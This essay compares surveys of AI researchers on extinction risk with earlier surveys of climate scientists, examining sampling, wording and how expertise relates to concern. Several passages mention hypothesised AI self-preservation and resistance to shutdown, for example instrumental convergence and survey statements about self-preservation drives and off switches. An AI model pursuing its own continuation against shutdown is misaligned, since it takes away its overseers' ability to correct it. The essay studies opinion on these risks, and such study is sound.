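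Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after advanced AI arrives, particularly whether very capable AI would displace people within decades or over centuries. Differing expectations about the arrival date explain less of it. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

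The institute traces this to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

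A commenter on the institute's summary objected to that last contrast, noting that the first item in the concerned group's own account was that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The correction is useful because multiplying the chances of several steps can make extinction look unlikely, but it can also make survival look unlikely if survival is what requires several things to go right. A person's estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default, and the debate produced no agreed way of choosing one.

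### Field's survey of what specialists know

Severin Field, a researcher who took part in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, tested the simpler explanation that sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from his fellowship. About 10% replied, giving him 111 participants, of whom 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire.

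Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of participants "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results the 21% are people who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the true figure is probably higher. Familiarity was still low for an idea so central to the case for danger, and 70% of the academics had never heard of it or only heard of it. A third of all participants had never heard of, or only heard of, the alignment problem, the general challenge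 of making AI pursue human interests.

Participants also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of them, with the overall share who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
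| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

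Field stresses the first result, which the abstract rounds to 78%, as common ground, but the agreement is weak. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least 20% must have held both opinions.

Field identifies two outlooks from the correlations between answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will be enough. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Preferences about how soon to have general AI show a similar division. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated the statement 1.8.

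Field's figures suggest that the tool and agent views are better understood as two ends of a range of opinion, from relaxed to alarmed with many researchers in the middle, than as two separate camps. Correlated answers could appear in either case, but the spread of answers fits a range better. On whether the risks are overstated, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter, was 1.19. It would have been 1.41 if people had chosen the five options equally often, and 2 if half had strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed.

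### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field found that people who knew less about safety ideas worried less. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. In his conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to −0.40.

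The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew about it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% believed AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

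Field suggests that some scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who think it is science fiction. Similarly, people who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that astronomers reject astrology because they haven't studied it enough.

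The safety researchers in the sample make the link even harder to interpret. They were about 9% of participants, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the statements. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, their strong rejection of the idea that the risks are overstated would alone produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. Field could check this by repeating the analysis without them.

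He did run an experiment on cause and effect, in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants liked Russell's passage best. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the rise could have been due to chance. With about 22 people for each text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and a few minutes' reading reveals little about the effect of years of study. The experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea that knowledge causes concern.

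The institute's 2023 project is a better test, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's case. Their estimates of the risk stayed close to one in a thousand. Superforecasters may respond to arguments differently from machine-learning researchers, and the institute recruited these people because they disagreed strongly. Even so, they show that a person can know the case for danger well and reject it.

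People who know the safety literature best also disagree with each other. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, many of them leaders in AI safety, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could also include nuclear war or a pandemic. Some respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One put extinction alone below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

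These specialists' estimates have an interquartile range of 36 percentage points, compared with 24 in AI Impacts' 2024 survey of ordinary AI researchers, so they are more divided by that measure. They are much less divided in relative terms, since their upper quartile is under four times the lower, compared with 25 times in the larger survey. This smaller ratio may reflect who attends such meetings rather than what they know. People who think the danger is negligible seldom attend, and leaving out the lowest answers would reduce the ratio even if knowledge had no effect on agreement.

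The answer also depends on what kind of knowledge counts as expertise. Field's most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than others with the technical ideas of machine learning. In climate research, the expertise gradient concerned knowledge of the climate itself. AI has two candidates for the relevant expertise, and they support different conclusions about the risk. A sceptic can argue that people who build AI understand it best, while someone worried about extinction can reply that building today's systems teaches little about controlling much more capable ones.

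AI Impacts found the same general pattern in its far larger 2023 survey, where those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, so the pattern is probably real. There is only weak evidence that knowledge causes the higher estimates. Researchers could learn more by teaching a random half of a large group about AI safety for several weeks and asking everyone for a probability a year later.

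### Different questions, different worries

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for them treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science. They invited a random selection of people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Their survey instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted the replies into about 50 categories.

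No single worry dominated, with malicious use the most common at 10.6% of replies, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Press reports highlighted the 3% for existential risk, but that figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together these three categories made up at most 8.4% of replies, or somewhat less if some replies fell into more than one. Worry about losing control of AI was therefore about as common as worry about misinformation, although still a minority concern.

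O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a single number can leave out a great deal, but so does a question about a person's greatest worry. The team also concludes that the researchers closest to the technology are the most uncertain about it. Its evidence is mainly that researchers gave varied answers, which shows that their views differ rather than that each of them is uncertain.

Their results help to explain who worries. Of the respondents, 51% thought artificial general intelligence inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Doubt about whether such machines are possible may matter more among AI researchers than it did in the institute's 2023 project, where both sides expected them. In Field's survey, only 27% thought existing methods could produce general AI.

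The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the risks within their own expertise. On average, they estimated that if current practice continued, AI systems with dangerous capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance.

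In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at 0.35%. The sixtyfold difference between the two studies does not show an equal rise in alarm, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi experts' definition could be met by a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. The Delphi figures are also means, while the tournament reported medians.

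In a second scenario, where governments and companies make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts' average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and their average for AI that pursues unintended goals fell eight points to 9%. The institute's 2023 participants also disagreed about how well society would respond. Anyone who answers a plain question about extinction has to guess at that response, so some of the spread in the large surveys may reflect different opinions of governments and companies rather than of AI.

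After three rounds of discussion, the experts still disagreed about which risks concerned them most. Each could choose three top concerns, yet only 27% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed more about who should act, assigning high responsibility for nearly every risk to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### Public statements

In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other public statements have followed since AI Impacts finished its last large survey in December 2024. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

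We can learn almost nothing about the distribution of opinion from the number of signatures on an open letter, because it has no response rate. Nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign, or whether they declined because they disagreed, disliked a phrase or feared trouble with an employer.

Signing the 2023 statement also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI less than a 1% chance and still wanted AI to receive the largest share of extra money for reducing existential risks. They could have sincerely signed the statement alongside someone who thought disaster nearly certain. The signatures do show that a number of accomplished researchers take the danger seriously, which answers the claim that only outsiders do.

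Prominent sceptics state their positions clearly, but their statements can't show how many colleagues agree with them either. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of doom below 1%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues argued that most researchers seem to see AI in much the same way, as something whose main dangers lie in how people use it.

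Public argument also tends to leave out researchers with intermediate estimates. A researcher who thinks the risk is about 5%, and isn't sure of that, has little reason to argue about it publicly. Yet in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, half of the respondents gave answers between 1% and 25%.

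## Early one-off surveys of climate scientists, 1978 to 1992

Surveys of climate scientists began with small panels and one-off questionnaires. Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992) reported on their own survey and reviewed six others in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*. At the time, people with opposing views on global warming all claimed that the scientific consensus supported them, though few researchers had studied what scientists thought.

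### The panel of 1978

In the early 1970s, droughts on several continents ruined harvests and raised grain prices. Scientists and journalists argued over whether the planet would soon warm or cool, and American officials wanted a forecast they could use for planning. In *Climate change to the year 2000* (1978), the National Defense University tried to provide one from expert opinion.

The university, which trains US military officers, chose 28 experts for their competence and the variety of their views. It sent them a graph of past temperatures across most of the Northern Hemisphere and asked them to extend it to the year 2000. Each expert drew three lines: a middle forecast, a low one that temperatures had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high one that they had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

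Of the nineteen experts who answered this question, one expected large cooling, three moderate cooling, ten little change from the previous thirty years, four moderate warming and one large warming. The university averaged their forecasts and concluded that the climate of 2000 would most likely resemble that of the recent past, with a small chance of catastrophic change.

Stewart and Glantz objected in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985) that this average suggested a consensus that didn't exist. The forecasts for large cooling and large warming didn't overlap, but when averaged they cancel out and look like support for no change. The university had given more weight to panellists with higher expertise ratings, but this made little difference. Even counting everyone who expected warming four times as much as everyone else would have raised the average forecast only from 0.11°C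 to 0.29°C.

The conclusion matched the opinion of the largest group, but it hid the disagreement on the panel. Nine people, nearly half the panel, expected something else, and they disagreed among themselves about the direction of the change. The forecast reached a wide audience because a report to President Carter relied on it and the State Department sent more than 5,000 copies of that report to other governments. One of the organisers told Stewart and Glantz that the raw data no longer existed, so nobody can redo the calculation from the original answers.

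The four experts who predicted cooling don't show that this view was common, because the university had deliberately chosen a varied panel. Stewart and Glantz suggest that cooling may have been the prevailing view in the early 1970s, but Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) call the supposed consensus on cooling a myth. According to the American Institute of Physics, even scientists who thought warming likely didn't expect it to become evident until around 2000, so the ten panellists who expected little change by then didn't necessarily doubt long-term warming.

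### Disagreement about the amount of warming

Scientists had largely stopped predicting cooling by 1990, when only 1.9% of respondents to one survey expected it over the next hundred years. They now disagreed about how much the planet would warm.

Slade (1990), in *A survey of informed opinion*, questioned 21 scientists who studied climate change or followed it closely. In March 1990 the newsletter *Global Environmental Change Report* wrote to 1,500 researchers picked at random from a list of 5,000. In 1991 Singer and Winston, of the Science and Environmental Policy Project, wrote to 102 people who had reviewed or contributed to the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In October 1991 the polling company Gallup telephoned 400 members of two American societies, one for meteorologists and one for geophysicists.

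| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense University, 1978 | 19 of 28 chosen experts | Change in temperature by 2000 | 4 expected cooling, 10 little change, 5 warming |
| Slade, 1989 | 21 scientists | Is a forecast of 3–5°C of warming about right? | 13 said about right, 3 too high, 2 too low |
| Newsletter, 1990 | 331 of 1,500 researchers | Chance of at least 2°C of warming within 100 years | Almost 40% gave 75% or more; about 30% gave less than 50% |
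| Singer and Winston, 1991 | 33 of 102 IPCC reviewers and contributors | Warming if greenhouse gases double | From 0.5°C to 5°C, most often 2°C |
| Gallup, 1991 | 400 society members | Chance of at least 2°C of human-caused warming within 50 to 100 years | 22% gave 70% or more; 26% gave less than 30%; 16% didn't know |

All five questions are about magnitude, but their deadlines and wording differ too much to show a trend. The two largest surveys both found substantial groups on each side. In Gallup's survey, about as many people thought 2°C of warming likely as thought it unlikely, and roughly another third gave answers in between.

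Slade's group agreed most, but his survey is also among the weakest. He didn't report how he chose the scientists or how many refused, and his question about 3–5°C gave no date for the warming. Most of his respondents also saw a moderate to high probability that better knowledge of clouds, oceans and the models' errors would "dramatically change" the predictions. They may have accepted the figure as the best available without much confidence in it.

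Among the IPCC report's reviewers and contributors, the highest estimate of warming was ten times the lowest. When Singer and Winston asked how much of the past century's roughly 0.5°C of warming was due to the greenhouse effect, the answers ranged from none to all.

Singer and Winston put the same questions to a group that had met in Phoenix to discuss alternatives to the prevailing view of global warming. The 14 members who replied gave estimates between 0°C and 1.5°C, a much narrower range than the IPCC contributors gave. This doesn't necessarily mean they knew more, since people who meet because they share a point of view are likely to give similar answers.

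### Belief and evidence

Of the newsletter's respondents, 96% agreed that more greenhouse gases would warm the planet. About three-quarters believed that human activity was already raising temperatures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Research, ‘Greenhouse Effect’ Is Tough to Prove*. But only 41% thought the available scientific evidence supported that conclusion, and 71% said the past century's rise was within the range of normal fluctuation.

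A person could hold all of these views without contradiction. A scientist could be confident that carbon dioxide was warming the planet and still think that the temperature record didn't yet prove it. At least 46% of the newsletter's respondents must have believed in human-caused warming and also thought that the rise so far was within the natural range.

According to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, 66% of Gallup's respondents believed that human-caused warming was already happening and 10% disagreed. *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* (Lichter 2008) reports that only 41% thought the evidence at the time substantiated it. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of the respondents believed in human-caused warming but didn't think the evidence had substantiated it.

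It is hard to say whether climate scientists in 1991 accepted human-caused warming, because about two-thirds believed it was happening but only a minority thought the evidence showed it. Even many IPCC contributors tended to agree with their report's statement that scientists could not yet use observations to attribute a large part of the warming to greenhouse gases.

The answer options also affected the results. The newsletter asked whether global temperatures had risen over the past century and allowed only "yes" or "no", and 81% said yes. Gallup asked the same question but also accepted "don't know", and 60% said yes while 25% said they didn't know. Stewart and colleagues give this as an example of how small differences in wording or sampling can change a result. The extra option probably explains most of the difference here, because 80% of the Gallup respondents who answered yes or no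 said yes.

Gallup also asked how developed the science was. Although the respondents disagreed about the size of the warming, 90% chose "emerging science" over "fairly mature science".

### The survey of 118 scientists

In November 1991, Stewart and colleagues posted a questionnaire on SCIENCEnet, a computer network with over 4,000 subscribers, most of them ocean or atmospheric scientists. They received 118 replies by the end of January. Nine in ten respondents worked in the United States or Canada, and 69% said much of their research dealt directly with global climate change.

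The respondents had selected themselves, so the team wrote to a random sample of subscribers to find out why others hadn't taken part. Only 4 of the 106 people sampled had completed the questionnaire. Of the 71 who explained why they hadn't, 61% had not seen or read it, and many of the others had no time or did unrelated research. Hostility to the subject doesn't seem to have stopped many people from responding. But fewer than one in ten of those who read the announcement replied, and Stewart and colleagues warn against using their percentages to describe the whole field.

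The main question concerned the IPCC's forecast that, without new limits on emissions, the planet would warm by about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. Respondents estimated the probability that the true rate would fall within this range. Answers ran from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 59%. The most common answer was 50%, which some may have chosen because they didn't know.

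Respondents who gave less than 90% then supplied their own best guess and a range they thought had a 90% chance of being right. For everyone else, the team entered the IPCC's figures. Of the 97 best guesses, 50 were lower than the IPCC's and only 8 were higher. Nobody's best guess was cooling, although 28 of 100 ranges allowed for it. Most ranges also started below the IPCC's lower limit, while their upper limits were evenly balanced around the IPCC's. Those who doubted the forecast therefore mostly doubted that warming would be so fast, and few respondents ruled out rapid warming.

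Stewart and colleagues grouped respondents with similar answers using a statistical method called K-means. They had 92 usable sets of answers but excluded three respondents who gave extremely wide ranges and may have misread the question as one about total warming. The other 89 fell into three groups. The last column of the table shows how respondents rated the statement that "a delay in taking action is the proper policy", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

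| Group | Scientists | Chance that the IPCC's range is right | Best guess per decade | Width of own range | Support for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 13 | 22% | 0.06°C | 0.30°C | 2.8 |
| Uncertain | 39 | 55% | 0.19°C | 0.57°C | 2.3 |
| Close to the IPCC | 37 | 85% | 0.33°C | 0.38°C | 1.6 |

Over a century, these average guesses amount to about 0.6°C, 1.9°C and 3.3°C. The team compares the groups to the "doves", "owls" and "hawks" that Glantz described in 1988. Doves didn't expect the greenhouse threat to materialize, owls were undecided, and hawks found the evidence very convincing.

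The three groups are a useful summary, but K-means divides people into groups even when their opinions form a continuous range, so the result doesn't prove that the field had three separate camps. The group closest to the IPCC may also look more uniform than it was, because the team had filled in the IPCC's figures for anyone who gave its range at least a 90% chance.

The survey is especially useful for separating disagreement among scientists from each scientist's own uncertainty. The sceptical group's average guess was 0.27°C per decade lower than that of the group closest to the IPCC. But a typical member of the uncertain group gave a range about twice as wide as that gap, with a lower limit close to the sceptics' and an upper limit close to the other group's. Many scientists in the middle thought either side could turn out to be right.

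### What the respondents thought their colleagues believed

Most respondents (75%) disagreed that delaying action was the proper policy, while 18% agreed. Even the sceptical group leaned slightly against delay, on average.

Other statements concerned what scientists in general believed. The team took these from well-known scientists but did not tell respondents who had made them. Some 62% of respondents agreed that "there is little doubt among scientists that global mean temperature will increase", while 31% disagreed. Half agreed that most scientists would expect the effects to be substantial, and 31% disagreed.

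Respondents seem to have judged the consensus partly from their own opinions. Both groups were describing the same profession, but the group closest to the IPCC gave the statement about little doubt an average of 4.2 on the five-point scale, while the sceptical group gave it 2.2.

The sceptics and the other respondents may have been listening to different people. When Stewart and colleagues asked whose opinion on future warming they would most respect, respondents named 119 people, none more than 15 times. Syukuro Manabe and Stephen Schneider tied for the most mentions, none of them from the 13 sceptics. Four sceptics named Richard Lindzen, who had written that scientists agreed only on increasingly trivial points. The answers don't show whether respondents took their views from these scientists or respected them because they already agreed with them.

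### Did specialists have more doubts?

Of the 60 respondents who said much of their research was directly related to climate change, 13 were in the sceptical group, compared with none of the other 27. The respondents closest to the subject were therefore more likely to doubt the IPCC's forecast.

This is weak evidence. If the two sets of scientists had been equally sceptical, about four of the 27 would have been in the sceptical group, so the result depends on the absence of about four people. The team's statistical test gives a 3% chance of a result this strong if there was no real connection. But the team tested five research activities and found a connection with only one. If none of the five mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking this convincing would still be about 15%. Respondents' ratings of their familiarity with climate research had no clear connection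 with which group they were in.

Self-selection could also have produced the gradient. Sceptics who worked on climate change had more reason than other sceptics to fill in a questionnaire about global warming, because it concerned their own work. Stewart and colleagues call the connection only "a weak tendency", and only 13 of the 60 specialists were in the sceptical group.

The 2009 survey that Skeptical Science cites found the opposite gradient. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2009 question was whether human activity contributed significantly to climate change, while the sceptics of 1991 doubted a forecast of how fast the planet would warm. Someone could accept that human activity contributed significantly and still doubt the forecast.

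Stewart and colleagues found stronger evidence that training was linked to uncertainty. Sixteen of the 22 atmospheric scientists were in the uncertain group, compared with 23 of the 67 other scientists. A difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Atmospheric scientists may have known more about the weaknesses of the forecasts, such as the treatment of clouds. Their training seems to have made them less sure about the rate of warming, but there is no sign that it made them dismiss the danger.

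### Measuring agreement across the surveys

Stewart and colleagues combined 43 questions from five surveys (their own, Slade's, the newsletter's, Gallup's and the one sent to IPCC contributors) to see which topics divided scientists most. They left out the Phoenix group because Singer and Winston had chosen it for its point of view.

The team's agreement index is the percentage of respondents who chose the most popular answer to a question. If 70% say yes, 20% say no and 10% don't know, the index is 70%. For questions with five possible answers, the team merged the two on each side of the neutral point, so "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as one answer. Questions with fewer options tend to produce more agreement, so the team adjusted the scores for this and then averaged them by topic.

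| Topic | Questions | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that countries should adopt | 5 | 78.7% |
| Scientific principles and past climate trends | 3 | 72.2% |
| Confidence in the science and the climate models | 15 | 72.0% |
| Factors that influence warming | 3 | 67.4% |
| Whether human-caused warming is happening or will happen, and whether it is within the natural range | 6 | 63.7% |
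| Impacts of warming | 7 | 62.1% |
| Whether current evidence shows human-caused warming | 4 | 58.0% |

A high score shows that many respondents gave the same answer, whatever it was. The 72.0% for confidence in the science largely reflects a shared opinion that the science was still weak. Only 3 of the 33 IPCC contributors, for instance, thought the past century's climate record had adequately validated the models. In both the newsletter's survey and Gallup's, only 41% of respondents thought the evidence showed human-caused warming, so the lowest score, 58.0%, is not the share who held that view.

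The index also understates how much scientists disagreed. The team excluded questions with more than five possible answers, which all concerned probabilities or amounts of change, because it saw no objective way to score them. Those included the questions about 2°C of warming that had divided respondents widely. The team also weighted each question by its number of respondents, so the averages depend heavily on the largest surveys. A question in Gallup's survey counted about 19 times as much as one in Slade's.

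In the newsletter's survey, 89% favoured immediate steps to limit carbon dioxide emissions, but the question didn't name the steps or their cost. Stewart and colleagues call this possible "empty agreement", which might disappear once respondents saw the details. They add that scientists have no special expertise in policy, and that many may have favoured such measures for other reasons. The first objection also applies to AI researchers' support for giving safety research more priority, because those surveys didn't mention what society would have to give up for it.

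### Why the scientists disagreed

Flaws in the surveys may have caused some of the disagreement. Their samples were unrepresentative, many questions were vague, and respondents had to answer quickly about problems they might never have considered in that form. Stewart and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the disagreement, because surveys with different samples and wording found similar patterns.

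They also consider a political explanation. Limits on carbon dioxide would help environmentalists achieve older goals, such as saving energy and reducing pollution, but would cost industry money. Scientists might therefore have started from their politics and picked the evidence to match. The team replies that its three groups differed least on the most political question, whether to delay action. Across all the surveys, scientists also agreed more about policy than about the science.

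That reply is only partly convincing. If agreement on vague policy questions may mean little, it isn't good evidence that scientists had similar politics. Groups that forecast less warming were also less opposed to delay, with the sceptics least opposed. This fits the political explanation, but it would also happen if people who expected less warming saw less need to hurry. Stewart and colleagues accept that politics may have contributed and call for questions about specific policies.

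They think people overlook one explanation for disagreement, which is how experts make judgements. When scientists go beyond their data to make a prediction, they rely on the same mental processes as everyone else. They can consider only some of the relevant information, may give weight to things that don't matter, and aren't fully consistent. Two scientists can also choose different analogies or attach different importance to the same facts. The Forecasting Research Institute found a difference of this kind between the two sides in its 2023 project on AI risk.

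Stewart and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because their questionnaire didn't ask respondents how they had reached their forecasts. Their results show that respondents' training was connected with their answers, but can't explain why scientists with similar training and access to the same research disagreed.

### Five warnings about surveys

The team ends with five ways in which surveys of scientists can mislead. One is that they encourage people to make judgements without enough thought or preparation. For example, in its own survey the team discarded estimates from the three people with extremely wide ranges and from four others who had probably confused warming per decade with total warming. About 7 of the 104 people who gave estimates may have misread a question in their own area of interest.

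Surveys can also create an appearance of consensus by combining conflicting opinions, as the National Defense University did in 1978. Vague questions can instead exaggerate disagreement. For example, respondents who disagreed over whether the effects of warming would be "substantial" may have expected the same effects but understood the word differently.

The fourth warning is that surveys invite scientists to make value judgements outside their expertise, which readers may mistake for scientific findings. Whether to act before the science is certain depends partly on how much cost and risk people are willing to accept. Stewart and colleagues asked this question, but told respondents that they wanted their opinions as well-informed citizens.

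Finally, sponsors may misinterpret the results and use them for political ends. Stewart and colleagues accuse Greenpeace of this over a survey question about a runaway greenhouse effect. Outsiders can misreport a survey too. The radio host Rush Limbaugh claimed that, according to Gallup, 53% of climate researchers did not believe global warming had occurred and only 17% did. The Environmental Defense Fund traced the numbers to a 1992 newspaper column by George Will and found nothing like them in Gallup's results.

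## How climate scientists' answers changed when the questions were repeated

The surveys up to 1992 asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether opinion was changing. Two later projects repeated some earlier questions. In 2007 Robert Lichter of George Mason University had a polling company ask 489 American scientists several of Gallup's 1991 questions, word for word. The sociologist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch ran their own questionnaire in 1996, 2003, 2008 and 2013, though they reworded the main questions after the second round.

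### Gallup's questions after sixteen years

Lichter's pollsters mailed their survey to members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union, the same two societies whose members Gallup had telephoned.

| Answer | 1991 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperatures have risen over the past century | 60% | 97% |
| Current evidence substantiates human-caused warming | 41% | 74% |
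| At least an even chance of 2°C of warming within 50 to 100 years | 47% | 56% |
| At least an even chance that scientists will soon settle the human role | 47% | 69% |
| A great deal of confidence in what is known about the human sources of climate change | 22% | 29% |

Over sixteen years, twice the span of AI Impacts' surveys so far, agreement among these scientists rose by 37 percentage points on whether the planet had warmed and by 33 on whether the evidence showed a human cause, but by only nine on whether another 2°C of warming was likely. By the end, nearly all of them agreed that the planet had warmed, but they were still close to evenly divided on the 2°C question.

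Most of the 1991 respondents who didn't say yes had said they didn't know. Much of the rise from 60% to 97% therefore came from undecided scientists coming to say yes, and less from doubters changing their minds, so the change was less dramatic than it looks.

Lichter also writes that belief in human-induced warming had "more than doubled" since 1991. He seems to be comparing the 84% who personally believed in it in 2007 with the 41% who thought in 1991 that the evidence substantiated it. If the Environmental Defense Fund's figure of 66% for 1991 is right, belief rose by only 18 points, and the gap between believing in human-caused warming and thinking the evidence substantiated it shrank from 25 points to 10.

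Lichter's pollsters contacted only society members who were also listed in *American Men and Women of Science*, a biographical directory, so their respondents may have been more established than Gallup's. People may also answer a letter differently from a telephone call. These differences could account for a few points, but they seem unlikely to explain a rise of 33.

Respondents also thought the science had matured. The share who called it an emerging science fell from 90% to 40%, while 51% now called it fairly mature and 5% fully mature.

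The climate scientists still disagreed about the danger. Of those surveyed, 41% thought that, on current trends, climate change would pose a very great danger to the earth in the next 50 to 100 years, while 44% expected moderate danger and 13% relatively little. At least 43% must have believed in human-caused warming without expecting it to pose a very great danger. But 70% thought climate change would be very difficult to manage.

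### The questionnaires of 1996 and 2003

Bray and von Storch based their 1996 questionnaire on interviews with scientists in the United States, Canada and Germany. They mailed it, in the local languages, to scientists in those three countries and in Italy and Denmark, and 546 replied. They took the North American names from a mailing list and most of the German ones from the country's meteorological society. The 2003 survey was online, only in English, and received 558 replies from about 30 countries.

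Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), so a lower mean shows more agreement. The table gives the answers to the existence and attribution questions.

| Rating | Under way, 1996 | Under way, 2003 | Mostly human-caused, 1996 | Mostly human-caused, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly agree) | 10% | 31% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% | 18% | 24% |
| 3 | 26% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
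| 4 | 13% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 8% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| 6 | 11% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 7 (strongly disagree) | 5% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean rating | 3.39 | 2.41 | 4.17 | 3.62 |

(The columns fall short of 100% because of rounding and because some people skipped the question.)

Over seven years, the share of climate scientists who agreed that warming was certainly under way rose from 62% to 81%. The share who said it was caused mostly by human activity rose from 40% to 53%, or 56% of those who answered the question.

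Answers about whether warming was under way also moved closer together, as their standard deviation fell from 1.68 to 1.53. The average scientist had moved towards blaming human activity, but answers about the human cause were as divided as before. Their standard deviation went from 1.80 to 1.84, not far below the 2.0 that would result if respondents had chosen the seven ratings equally often, and one in ten still strongly disagreed.

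Scientists were less divided about future warming and whether policy decisions could wait. In 1996, 74% already agreed that warming would definitely occur at some point unless people changed their behaviour, and 80% rejected the statement that uncertainty about global warming meant there was "no need for immediate policy decisions". In 2003 the figures were 78% and 80%. Many respondents who doubted that people were the main cause of climate change so far must have expected them to cause warming later, and wanted governments to act before the science was settled.

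When asked an open question about the most pressing issue facing humanity, 5.6% of the climate scientists surveyed in 1996 named climate change or global warming, as did 7.9% in 2003. Half of the 1996 respondents named population pressure.

The attribution statement was vague. *a request for help* (2005), a post on the blog of the Australian economist John Quiggin, quotes a reader who found it too open-ended. "Climate change" could include the ice ages, which people didn't cause, and a scientist who thought people were responsible for 40% of recent warming would also have had to disagree with "mostly". The post was a response to a newspaper article that had used the survey to claim that a quarter of climate scientists doubted that human-caused climate change was real, but a scientist could disagree with "mostly" without doubting that.

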